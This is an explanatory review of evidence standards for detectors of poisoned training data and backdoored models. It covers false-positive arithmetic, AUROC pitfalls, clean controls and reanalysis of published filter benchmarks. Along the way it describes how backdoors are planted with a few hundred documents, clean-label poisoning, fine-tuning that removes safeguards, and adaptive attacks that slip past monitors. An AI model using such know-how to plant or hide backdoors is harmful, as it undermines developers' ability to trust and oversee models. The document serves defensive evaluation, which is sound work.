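# Evidence Standards for Detectors of Poisoned Training Data

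## What a detection claim says and how it is scored

Data poisoning is an attack that changes how a machine learning system behaves by tampering with the data it learns from. The attacker may add new training examples or alter existing ones, and each such example is called a poisoned sample. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that generates signatures for computer worms. Two years later, another group showed that spam stuffed with ordinary words could teach a spam filter to block legitimate mail. The problem has grown with the size of training sets. Developers now scrape large quantities of text and images from the public web, and *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) observed that they often cannot properly vet that much data.

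Researchers and companies have responded with detectors, which they say can distinguish poisoned data, or models trained on it, from clean data or models. They often summarize a detector's performance as a single high percentage. How much that figure means depends on what the detector labels, what its makers fitted it to, and above all how many clean items it flags by mistake, because poison is rare in almost any data people would check.

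### Kinds of poisoning

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, as with the spam filter, and the drop in ordinary performance usually reveals it. A backdoor, or trojan, is harder to notice because it is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to identify any person wearing a shirt with a certain symbol. The symbol is the trigger, and the system works normally on everyone else. The *backdoor pattern* entry in NIST's online glossary gives a simpler example, a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return whatever label the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

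In some targeted attacks, the attacker poisons the training set so that the trained model misclassifies one chosen image without a trigger or any other change to that image. A detector that looks for triggers in incoming images cannot detect these attacks.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, calls the two kinds dirty-label and clean-label. In dirty-label poisoning the attacker changes the label along with the example, so that a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it goes into the training set as a speed limit sign. In clean-label poisoning every altered example keeps its correct label. NIST's example is malware classification, where an attacker can submit files to a shared threat database but antivirus tools that the attacker doesn't control supply the labels.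 The term "clean-label" can mislead. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that several attacks described this way produced visibly distorted pictures, including a cat that a viewer could no longer recognise.

In adversarial fine-tuning, an adversary further trains a finished model on data chosen to plant harmful behaviour or remove safeguards. For example, a customer of a fine-tuning service might upload conversations that teach a chatbot to answer requests it had learned to refuse. This differs from "adversarial training", which usually means that a developer adds deliberately misleading inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data so that the model learns to resist them.

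### What the detector labels

A detector can label a training sample, a whole dataset, a trained model, or an input to a deployed model. Which of these is useful depends on the user. A developer who scrapes text from the web wants to know which documents to drop, and a buyer of a ready-made dataset wants to know whether to accept it. Someone who downloads a model from a public hub usually has no training data to inspect, so they need a label for the model itself. The operator of a running service may care most about incoming requests.

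A good result for one unit does not carry over to another, partly because the right answer can differ. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters, small add-on files of weights that fit a language model to a task, to spot prompt injections, inputs that try to override an AI system's instructions. With 10 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the trigger got a malicious input past the adapter 1.7% of the time, the same rate as for an adapter trained without poison. With 25 poisoned examples, it worked every time. At 10 examples, then, a sample detector that finds the poison is correct, and so is a model detector that passes the adapter. The number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work also depends on the model. On a version of the same base model with about five times as many parameters, five poisoned examples gave 58% attack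 success.

The opposite mismatch, a backdoored model with a clean training set, can also occur. Abad and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a backdoor through malicious training code or by editing a model's weights directly. A detector that classified every training sample correctly would miss such a backdoor.

Even when the poison is in the data, converting one kind of verdict into another changes the error rates. Suppose a sample detector wrongly flags 1% of clean examples, and its user rejects any dataset that contains a flag. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a clean dataset the size of Lelle's (546 examples) is 1 − 0.99^546, or 99.6%, so the user would reject nearly every clean dataset of that size.

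Detection during use is difficult for a different reason, because a backdoored model may run for months before its trigger appears. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem et al., 2026) detects triggered inputs using a common technique for speeding up language models, in which a small model proposes the next words and a large one accepts or rejects them. A triggered backdoor shifts the large model towards the attacker's text but does not affect the small model, so the large model accepts fewer of the proposed words. The paper states that the method does not certify the large model as clean. A week without alerts is consistent with either a clean model or a dormant backdoor.

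### What a detector learns from

The detectors of most interest here are learned, meaning that their scoring rule or threshold comes from data or that a trained model does the scoring. Older filters apply hand-written rules instead. Where a learned detector fails depends largely on what it was fitted to.

The least demanding option is to use clean data alone. Wen and colleagues measure the average and spread of the acceptance rate on ordinary traffic, and raise an alarm when a query falls too far outside the normal range. This requires no example of an attack and no knowledge of the trigger. However, any unusual query can look suspicious, so the quality of the clean reference set matters a good deal. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector for models that read both images and text raised fewer false alarms as the clean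 reference set grew.

A second group of detectors is trained on known attacks. NIST describes one, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which trains a classifier on clean and backdoored models and then uses it to classify a new model. Training can require thousands of these models. Developers choose which attacks to include in training, so a high score on new examples of the same attacks is weak evidence that the detector can catch other kinds.

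Other detectors work on a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. Activation Clustering, another of NIST's examples, groups training samples by their activations in the hope that the poisoned ones will form their own cluster. It may not need a clean reference or a list of past attacks, but it does need the poisoned samples to differ noticeably from the clean ones. NIST notes that filtering training data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it.

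### Rates, thresholds and AUROC

Two numbers describe how a detector behaves at a given setting. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned units it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean units it flags. To measure the false positive rate, the evaluator needs a clean control, meaning unpoisoned data or models, and must run the detector on it in the same way as on the poisoned ones.

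Most detectors return a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more poison but also flags more clean material, so each pair of true and false positive rates applies to one threshold. A true positive rate quoted alone is nearly meaningless, since a detector that flags everything scores 100%. Some evaluators fix one rate and report the other. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a study of poisoned training pairs for models that combine several kinds of data, reports the false positive rate at the point where the detector catches every poisoned pair.

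The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, called AUROC or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned unit scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, which makes it both convenient and misleading.

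A detector can have an AUROC of 0.999 and still catch no poison at a false positive rate of 0.05%. This happens if it ranks 0.1% of clean units above all the poison and the other 99.9% below it. A false positive rate of 0.05% then puts the threshold among the high-scoring clean units, above every poisoned unit. The failure has little effect on AUROC because the part of the curve below a false positive rate of 0.1% can contribute at most 0.001 to the area.

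Such failures have occurred in membership inference, where the task is to guess whether a given example was in a model's training set. This is a different question from poisoning, but it uses the same kind of score. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examined a simple method that guesses "yes" when the model's error on the example is low. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but its true positive rate was 0% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. An overall score can also understate a method's usefulness. A method that identifies 0.1% of the members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUROC of only about 0.51. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes two methods that tied at an AUROC of about 0.81 on one set of images, although one identified far more members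 at very low false positive rates. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, along with the full curve on a logarithmic scale so that results at low false positive rates are visible. The same advice applies to poison detectors.

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Wen and colleagues built a monitor whose AUROC ranged from 0.929 to 0.974 across four backdoors. To catch 95% of triggered queries, it also had to flag 3.3% to 9.7% of clean ones, or 33,000 to 97,000 false alarms per million clean queries. Wen and colleagues consider that manageable. It may be if an alarm only sends the query to a safer model, but it is much less so if each alarm calls a human analyst.

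A detector with a perfect AUROC can still fail if its threshold does not work on new material. Lelle also tested a detector that inspects an adapter's weights without running it. The adapters came in three sizes, set by a parameter called the rank, and at each rank the detector separated poisoned from clean adapters with an AUROC of 1.000. But with the threshold that gave no false alarms at rank 16, the detector missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Lelle points out that the rank is written in a file that ships with the adapter, so a user can calibrate for each rank separately. This fix works because the relevant difference is known, which is often not the case.

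These figures are all for an attacker who does not respond to the detector. Scores against an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and adjusts the attack to it, need to be reported separately. Wen and colleagues tested adaptive attacks and concluded that an attacker who hides from their monitor loses most of the backdoor's effect. Their results mostly support this, but one adapted attack still succeeded on 92% of triggered inputs while the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.557, close to chance.

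### When poison is rare

The usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on how common poison is, even though true and false positive rates do not. A realistic example needs an estimate of the smallest amount of poison that can do damage, and the best known estimate is from October 2025.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes experiments on 72 language models trained from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained larger models on more text, with the largest getting more than 20 times as much as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For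 some model sizes, they also ran the experiment with half and double the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each configuration.

The attack was scored by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable a text is, on 300 prompts. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

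Five years earlier, Schwarzschild and colleagues had found a related problem with image classifiers. When they held the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, attack success followed no consistent trend. The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned, therefore means little without the absolute number of poisoned samples.

The 2025 result has limits. Gibberish is a crude behaviour that is easy to measure, and Anthropic said in its own account of the work that it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that backdoors planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training.

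Suppose a collection of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Many papers would present those rates as a strong result.

| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 250 | 9,999,750 |
| Flagged | about 238 | about 100,000 |
| Missed or passed | about 12 | about 9.9 million |

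The share of flags that are correct is the number of poisoned documents flagged divided by the total number of documents flagged. Here that is 238 out of roughly 100,238, or about 0.24%. Better sensitivity would hardly change this, since even if the detector caught all 250 poisoned documents, only 0.25% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about 238 of the 9,999,750 clean documents, a false positive rate of about 0.0024%, or some 400 times lower than the original 1%.

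In larger collections, a smaller share of a detector's flags is correct, because there are more clean documents while the number of poisoned ones an attacker needs may stay the same. The poisoned documents in the 2025 experiments averaged 1,680 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If ordinary documents are about as long, the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model amount to about 155 million documents. The same detector would then flag about 1.5 million clean documents, and about 0.015% of its flags would be correct.

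How much this matters depends on what people do with the flagged documents. A developer who drops them all from the collection of 10 million without review loses 1% of the text, which may be tolerable. About a dozen poisoned documents remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the 2025 experiments, so on these figures the detector is good enough despite looking weak. That conclusion assumes that the detector catches 95% of the attacker's actual documents and that the attacker hasn't published twenty times as many. The detector is much less useful for finding out whether an attack took place or who is behind it, because reading every flagged document at one minute each would take around 1,670 hours.

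### What zero false alarms can show

Many evaluations report no false alarms, but an observed rate of zero puts only an upper limit on the true rate. That limit depends on how many clean units the evaluators tested, so a report of zero false alarms does not by itself solve the base-rate problem.

If a detector's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of n independent clean units is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate when no clean unit is flagged, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit is about 45% for 5 clean units, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. Beyond a few dozen units, it is approximately 3/n.

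To support the 0.0024% false positive rate from the example above, a detector would have to pass roughly 125,000 clean documents without a single false alarm. That is feasible for documents but not for trained models, because each additional clean model has to be trained or found. Evaluations of model detectors often use very few clean models. Lelle's weight inspection on the larger base model, for instance, had four clean adapters. Passing all four would leave an upper limit of about 53% on the false positive rate. By the same arithmetic, catching five out of five backdoored models supports a true positive rate of at least 55% at the same level of confidence.

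The formula also assumes that the clean units are independent. Near-copies of one document, or models that share most of their training, provide less evidence than the same number of independent units. The threshold also has to be fixed before the test. If the evaluators chose it because it passes every clean unit in their set, zero false positives on that set were guaranteed, and the false positive rate has to be estimated on clean units that played no part in the choice.

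## Clustering filters for poisoned images

Two filters from 2018, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, remain the usual baselines for finding poisoned samples in image datasets. Both require a training set with class labels. The defender trains a classifier on the untrusted data, lets it learn any backdoor the data contain, and then examines the network's internal representation of each image. Neither filter requires a clean reference set. This is much of their appeal, but it also lets a defender run them without ever learning their false positive rate.

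### Two ways to split a class

In the later layers of a neural network, images that the network treats alike tend to have similar activations, also called representations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, process these one class at a time:

1. Average the representations of all images with a given label and subtract the average from each.
2. Find the direction along which the centred representations vary most. In linear algebra this is the top singular vector of the matrix that holds them.
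3. Score each image by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender's upper estimate of the number of poisoned ones.

After doing this for every class, the defender retrains the network from scratch on the remaining images.

The method should work because a trigger is a strong clue to the label the attacker chose, and training amplifies that clue until the poisoned images are far from the clean ones in the same class. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned and about 24.5σ apart when 1% is. Tran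 and colleagues call the constant somewhat arbitrary, but the dependence on ε means that a smaller share of poisoned images must lie farther from the clean images.

The test used CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes. Adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class produced backdoors with attack success rates between 74% and 99.9%. The filter deleted nearly all the poisoned images, though in its worst run it left 57 of 250. Even in that run, the backdoor disappeared after retraining.

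The paper gives no false positive rate, but the fourth step fixes one in advance. With an estimate of 500 poisoned images, the filter deletes 750 images from each class, which is 7,500 of the 50,000 images in a clean copy of CIFAR-10, or 15%, whatever the images look like. In the published reviews from NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that nobody had checked whether harmless outliers or a very mixed class would trick the algorithm. The published paper does include tests on a class that merges cats and dogs, and the filter left at most 6 poisoned images in them, but all of those tests used poisoned data.

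Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, compress the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per image. They then run k-means on each class separately. This standard algorithm sorts points into a chosen number of groups, here two, by distance to each group's centre. It returns two groups whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs another rule to decide if either group is suspicious.

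Chen and colleagues propose three rules for deciding whether a group of images is poisoned. The one that takes the least compute compares group sizes. Poisoned images should be the minority, so the defender flags a group if its share of the class is smaller than the share an attacker could plausibly have poisoned. Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups separate. The rule that takes the most compute retrains the network without the group, then uses the new network to classify the group's images. The new network mostly gives clean images their existing label and poisoned images the label of the class they came from.

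On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clustering separated poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues also applied the three rules to clean versions of ten classes. The retraining rule classified all ten clean classes and their ten poisoned versions correctly. The silhouette scores overlapped, with clean classes scoring up to 0.11 and two poisoned classes scoring 0.09 and 0.10. Most clean classes split fairly evenly, but two split 30/70, much as a class with 30% poison would. The retraining rule had no false positives, but with only ten clean classes tested, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate per class is about 26%.

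Both filters assume that poisoned and clean samples with the same label separate inside the trained model. Theorists have since proved that every detector needs some assumption about the poison. Chen and colleagues suggest that this one should hold because a poisoned stop sign with a speed limit label still looks like a stop sign, and a network that can tell the two signs apart has to represent them differently. That explanation covers only dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the altered image already belongs to the class, so the network is less likely to represent it differently. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested Activation Clustering against four clean-label backdoors. It cut the success rate of one from 91% to 4%, but the other three still worked on 89% to 94% of triggered images.

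Clean images can also form separate clusters. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that happen to work on models trained without poison. Many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included triggered images, so Activation Clustering would have flagged the clean sets instead.

### The 2022 benchmark and its 80% rule

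Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested the separation assumption much more broadly in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. They ran six earlier detectors against 11 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of the same attacks on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs. All six follow what the paper calls a post-hoc workflow, in which the defender lets the attack succeed and then looks for traces of it in the backdoored model. The six are the two filters from 2018; SCAn and SPECTRE, which refine the clustering with better statistics; and SentiNet and STRIP, which look for abnormal model behaviour on individual images. A seventh detector scans images for unusual frequency patterns and doesn't use a model's behaviour. Qi and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and also ran every detector on unpoisoned versions of both datasets.

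Their own method, Confusion Training, is "proactive" because the defender changes the training to make the poison easier to detect. The defender keeps training the backdoored network on the suspect data, together with a small, heavily weighted set of clean images with random wrong labels. The wrong labels destroy the network's ability to classify ordinary images but leave the backdoor intact, because none of the mislabelled images contains the trigger. If the damaged network still predicts a training sample's given label, the sample is probably poisoned.

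Qi and colleagues count a detector as successful against an attack if its true positive rate exceeds 80%. The table below applies that rule to their results and adds the false positive rates on clean data.

| Detector | Successes on CIFAR-10 (of 11) | Successes on GTSRB (of 9) | False positive rate, clean CIFAR-10 | False positive rate, clean GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | 5 | 3 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
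| STRIP | 5 | 3 | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 5 | 5 | 15.0% | 39.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 4 | 6 | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| SCAn | 8 | 5 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| SPECTRE | 10 | 4 | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Frequency detector | 7 | 5 | 0.8% | 34.4% |
| Confusion Training | 11 | 9 | 2.2% | 3.3% |

The 15.0% for Spectral Signatures matches the quota worked out above and did not vary between runs. SPECTRE looks nearly as good as Confusion Training on CIFAR-10 but much worse on GTSRB, where it caught none of the poison in four of the nine attacks. Three of the 11 attacks aim to keep poisoned and clean samples from separating inside the model, and Activation Clustering caught none of the poison from those three on CIFAR-10.

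The 80% rule does not count false alarms. Spectral Signatures counts as successful against one attack on CIFAR-10 because it flagged 87.2% of the poisoned images, although it also flagged 48% of the clean ones. Meeting the rule is also weak evidence that the remaining poison no longer works. Against an attack on GTSRB that blends a faint picture into each image, Activation Clustering found 95.6% of the poisoned samples. After Qi and colleagues deleted everything it flagged and retrained, the backdoor still worked on 71.8% of triggered images. They report this figure too, and separately require complete defences to bring attack success below 20%.

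In tests by its inventors, Qi and colleagues, Confusion Training detected at least 94% of the poison in all 20 settings and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. Its true positive rate fell to 86.6% and 83.6% on two further attacks that they chose to challenge its assumptions. The method needs a clean set, of 2,000 images by default. With only 250, its false positive rate on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 rose from 2.2% to 12.5%. It also failed often with two of the four network designs they tried. In a later, less favourable comparison, Han and colleagues found that three clean-label backdoors kept success rates of 57% to 81% after Confusion Training.

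### Fusing the filters for medical images

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, September 2026) combined the two 2018 filters into one score and tested it with the controls that earlier papers often lacked. The clustering half uses the size rule with a fixed cutoff, flagging the smaller group only if it holds at most 35% of its class. The spectral half replaces each image's raw score with its rank within the class. The fused score averages the rank and the flag, which counts as 0 or 1.

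Tamang used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 small training X-rays of chests with or without pneumonia. The attack puts a small bright square in a corner of the image and changes the label. Tamang poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of each dataset and, for each case, trained five networks that differed only in the random seed, which fixes random choices such as the network's starting weights.

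On PneumoniaMNIST with 10% poisoning, the clustering flag alone caught 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned images across five seeds, with no false alarms. On clean data, it flagged nothing in any of the five runs. The fused score ranked the images better than the spectral score did (AUROC 0.996 against 0.894), but it could improve little on the clustering flag. In the one run for which Tamang reports the comparison, requiring both filters to agree reduced the number of poisoned images caught from 235 to 145, and there were no false alarms for it to remove.

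On clean CIFAR-10, the clustering filter's false alarms varied across five runs that differed only in their seed. It flagged no images in three runs, and 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images (3.46% and 3.00%) in the other two. Requiring both filters to agree did not eliminate the false alarms, because some clean images in those two runs also had high spectral ranks.

Tamang does not identify the cause. The counts equal 34.6% and 30.0% of a single class of 5,000 images, both below the 35% guard. Because the filter flags either a whole group or nothing, the most likely explanation is that one clean class happened to split unevenly in each of those two runs. Chen and colleagues had already seen 30/70 splits in clean classes.

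If the filter makes only one decision per class in each run, its perfect result on clean PneumoniaMNIST is weaker evidence than it appears. Five runs on 4,708 images gave 23,540 clean images without a false alarm, and the rule of 3/n would put the upper limit on the false positive rate at about 0.013%. But five runs with two classes contain only ten decisions, which raises the upper limit to about 26% per class. Even ten overstates the evidence, because every run used the same X-rays. On CIFAR-10 the filter probably made two wrong decisions out of 50.

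The guard also limits how much poison the filter can find. Relabeling poisoned images as one target class enlarges that class. If the class originally made up a share q of the dataset, and the attacker poisons a share p of the whole dataset, poison makes up p/(q + p) of the enlarged class. The target class in PneumoniaMNIST originally held about 26% of the images, so a 10% poisoning rate made the enlarged class 28% poison, which is below the guard. Each CIFAR-10 class holds 10% of the images, so the same rate made the target class half poison. Clustering then flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, and the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

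Setting p/(q + p) to 0.35 gives p = 0.54q. Even if k-means separates the poison perfectly, the filter can therefore flag at most about 5.4% of the dataset, or 2,700 images, as poison in one class of CIFAR-10. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, the limit is about 0.05%. Raising the guard would let the filter flag more poison, but also more clean groups, since an unpoisoned class often splits 40/60 or closer. Tamang notes that nobody checked whether k-means had separated the poison in the CIFAR-10 runs, so the guard is only a plausible cause of the failure.

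The spectral score failed in the same runs, with an AUROC of 0.545. Tamang has no explanation for this, but the mathematics of Tran and colleagues may explain it. Their condition applies only if less than half of the class is poisoned, because the filter measures distance from the class average. When a tenth of the class is poisoned, the average lies close to the clean images, and the centre of the poisoned group is nine times as far from it as the centre of the clean group. When half is poisoned, the average lies midway between the groups, so they get similar scores even if they are far apart. Performance worsens gradually as the poisoning rate approaches half.

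These tests cover one simple attack on two datasets of very small images, and Tamang says they do not establish how well the filters would work against poison designed to evade them.

### When false alarms do no harm

Some defenders accept many false alarms because they only want to clean the data. The best evidence for that position comes from Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They studied CLIP, which trains a model to match images with their captions. The 2018 filters do not directly apply because captions don't sort images into classes, so Huang and colleagues score each image by how isolated its representation is compared with those of its neighbours.

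The experiment used the 2.3 million pairs that could still be downloaded from CC3M, a dataset of images and captions from the web. Between 0.01% and 0.1% of the pairs were poisoned, or roughly 230 to 2,300, and the filter deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest scores. At least 99% of the roughly 230,000 deleted pairs were therefore not poisoned. After retraining, attack success fell below 1% for most triggers, and accuracy hardly changed.

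Huang and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring images to find out why losing them did so little damage. Some were placeholders with the text "this image is no longer available", still paired with the original caption, so training on them teaches the model nothing useful. They also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They recovered a trigger pattern linked to the cake from two models, and it changed the classification of 92% of test images on their own model and 99% on a public one. They regard this as an unintentional backdoor. An evaluator who knows only which samples the researchers poisoned would count all these images as false positives, although a developer would want them removed.

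So the excuse is reasonable when the developer only wants to drop suspect samples from a very large web dataset with plenty of junk in it. Even then, overall accuracy is a coarse check. The models in this study classified only about 17% of ImageNet test images correctly, and a loss of useful but uncommon images might not show up in that figure.

Discarding good images is much harder to excuse in curated data, where most flagged images are good ones. In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, a network trained on all of clean CIFAR-10 was 94.1% accurate. After Spectral Signatures discarded 15% of the images, accuracy fell to 91.3%. Activation Clustering discarded only 3.5%, but accuracy still fell to 91.6%, while STRIP discarded 10.3% and accuracy fell to 92.8%. The share of images discarded is therefore a poor predictor of lost accuracy, probably because Activation Clustering removes whole groups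 of similar images, while STRIP judges images one at a time.

Other filters reduce accuracy far more. Han and colleagues found that a filter called FLARE lowered the success rate of four clean-label backdoors to 10% or less, but the retrained networks were only 46% to 55% accurate, compared with about 95% without any filter. Networks this inaccurate have little practical use, so the low attack success rate has little value.

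False alarms can also fall mostly on one group of images. If those in Tamang's CIFAR-10 runs all came from a single class, the filter removed 3.46% of the dataset but more than a third of that class, perhaps including every image of one visual type. In a medical dataset, it could remove the X-rays from one kind of scanner or patient, and average accuracy might barely change. A developer who argues that false alarms do little harm should therefore filter a clean dataset, retrain on the remainder, and report accuracy for each class and any important subgroup.

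It does not help when the flag is used to judge the data or its supplier. A buyer who rejected any dataset with a flagged group would have rejected clean CIFAR-10 in two of Tamang's five runs.

### Clean controls for a sample filter

A clean control for a sample filter needs runs on data with no poison, because a filter can flag clean images at a different rate when poison is present. In Qi and colleagues' results, Spectral Signatures flagged 4.2% of the clean CIFAR-10 images when the dataset also contained a simple patch attack and 15.0% when it contained no poison. The control should use the same settings as the attack tests, including any estimate of how much poison to expect, because a user with clean data will not know to set that estimate to zero.

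A test for false alarms needs several training seeds. If 40% of seeds produce false alarms, as in Tamang's clean CIFAR-10 runs, a test with one seed misses the problem 60% of the time, and a test with three seeds misses it 22% of the time. Six seeds bring that below 5%. Evaluators should report each seed separately. The false positive rate averaged 1.3% over Tamang's five runs, but no single run had a rate close to that.

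Evaluators should test a filter on several datasets because it can work well on one and badly on another. The frequency detector, for example, flagged 0.8% of clean images in CIFAR-10 but 34.4% in GTSRB. At least one dataset should have classes that mix distinct kinds of image, as the NIPS reviewers asked in 2018, because a clustering filter is most likely to mistake natural subgroups for poison. For filters that flag whole groups, evaluators should report how many clean classes they tested and in how many runs, and calculate the upper limit on the false positive rate from the number of classes tested across those runs, not the number of images.

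## Backdoor detectors under weaker and stronger poisoning

A clean control gives the false positive rate, but the true positive rate depends on how much of the training set evaluators poison. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences most often poison 1% or 5% of the training set, and that only about one in twenty tries a rate as low as 0.5%. A detector that catches nearly every backdoor at 5% may miss many at 0.1%, even though the attack can work just as well at that rate.

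Attack strength can mean several things. The poisoning rate affects filters that compare poisoned samples with clean ones. The number of poisoned samples better predicts whether a model will learn the backdoor, at least in the language models that Souly and colleagues trained. The attack success rate measures the result, but finding it requires training a model and trying the trigger.

These measures can diverge widely. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers that made them mistake images of one class for another. With a small patch as the trigger, 50 poisoned images (0.1%) gave an attack success rate of 92%. With a slight warping of the whole image, reaching 91% took 2,500 (5%).

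### Retests at the lowest workable rate

Yang and colleagues retested earlier detectors at the lowest poisoning rate that still gave each attack a success rate of about 90%. These detectors classify trained models as backdoored or clean. For each class, most search for a change that makes the network assign clean images to that class. If one class is much easier to reach than the others, the detector flags the model and names that class as the attacker's target. The defender needs the model and usually some clean images, but not the training data.

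Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for each attack and ten clean models as controls. They ran every detector five times on each model because the searches start from random values. A detection counted only if the detector also named the right target class.

UNICORN's developers reported that it detected 95% of patch backdoors at a poisoning rate of 5%, but Yang and colleagues measured 54% at a rate of 0.1%. The detection rate of another detector, BTI-DBF, fell from 100% to 72%. The patch still worked on 99.9% of triggered images at the lower poisoning rate, so the detectors were missing working backdoors.

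The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. The last row is their own method, explained below.

| Detector | Clean models flagged | Patch on any image (0.1%) | Patch on one class (0.1%) | Warping on one class (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 48% | 54% | 80% | 18% |
| BTI-DBF, lenient threshold | 100% | 72% | 84% | 24% |
| BTI-DBF, strict threshold | 60% | 12% | 42% | 0% |
| MMBD | 14% | 82% | 66% | 0% |
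| MMBD with orthogonalization | 4% | 92% | 96% | 20% |

The false alarms are at least as damaging as the misses. UNICORN flagged clean models in 48% of runs. The original BTI-DBF always outputs a target class, so it cannot classify a model as clean, and Yang and colleagues had to add a threshold. At the lenient setting, it flagged every clean model, so the 72% measures only how often it identified the right class.

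The fall from 95% to 54% may partly reflect differences in training or implementation, because Yang and colleagues did not rerun UNICORN or BTI-DBF at 5%. Their better evidence comes from MMBD, an earlier detector from an overlapping group, which they ran at different poisoning rates. Against an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image, MMBD's detection rate rose from 0% at 1% poisoning to 66% at 10%. Against the warping attack on images of any class, it rose from 90% at 5% to 98% at 10%. Poisoning rate does affect detection, but the size of the effect varies greatly between attacks.

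### Searching outside a class's own features

For each class, MMBD searches for the input that gives that class the largest possible lead over the runner-up. It flags the model if one class's lead is far larger than the rest. It can falsely flag a clean model if a class has natural features distinctive enough to produce a large lead. It may also miss a backdoor if a weak trigger adds too little to the target class for it to stand out from classes with naturally large leads.

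Yang and colleagues observe that the target class's lead comes from both the trigger and the class's natural features, while any other class's lead comes from natural features alone. If the search avoids the natural features, the trigger should be most of what remains. They call this method class subspace orthogonalization.

They explain it with a linear classifier, which gives class k the score w_k · y for an input vector y and picks the class with the highest score. Under some training methods, w_k is a weighted sum of the training examples of class k. An ordinary detector looks for the unit-length y that maximises w_k · y. The modified detector considers only inputs at right angles to every clean training example of class k. For an unpoisoned class, the best score is then zero, because w_k contains only those examples. The weights of the target class also include a term αb, where b is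 a poisoned example and α is its weight. Part of αb is at right angles to the clean examples, and the best score equals the length of that part. In this idealised case, only the target class scores above zero, however weak the trigger.

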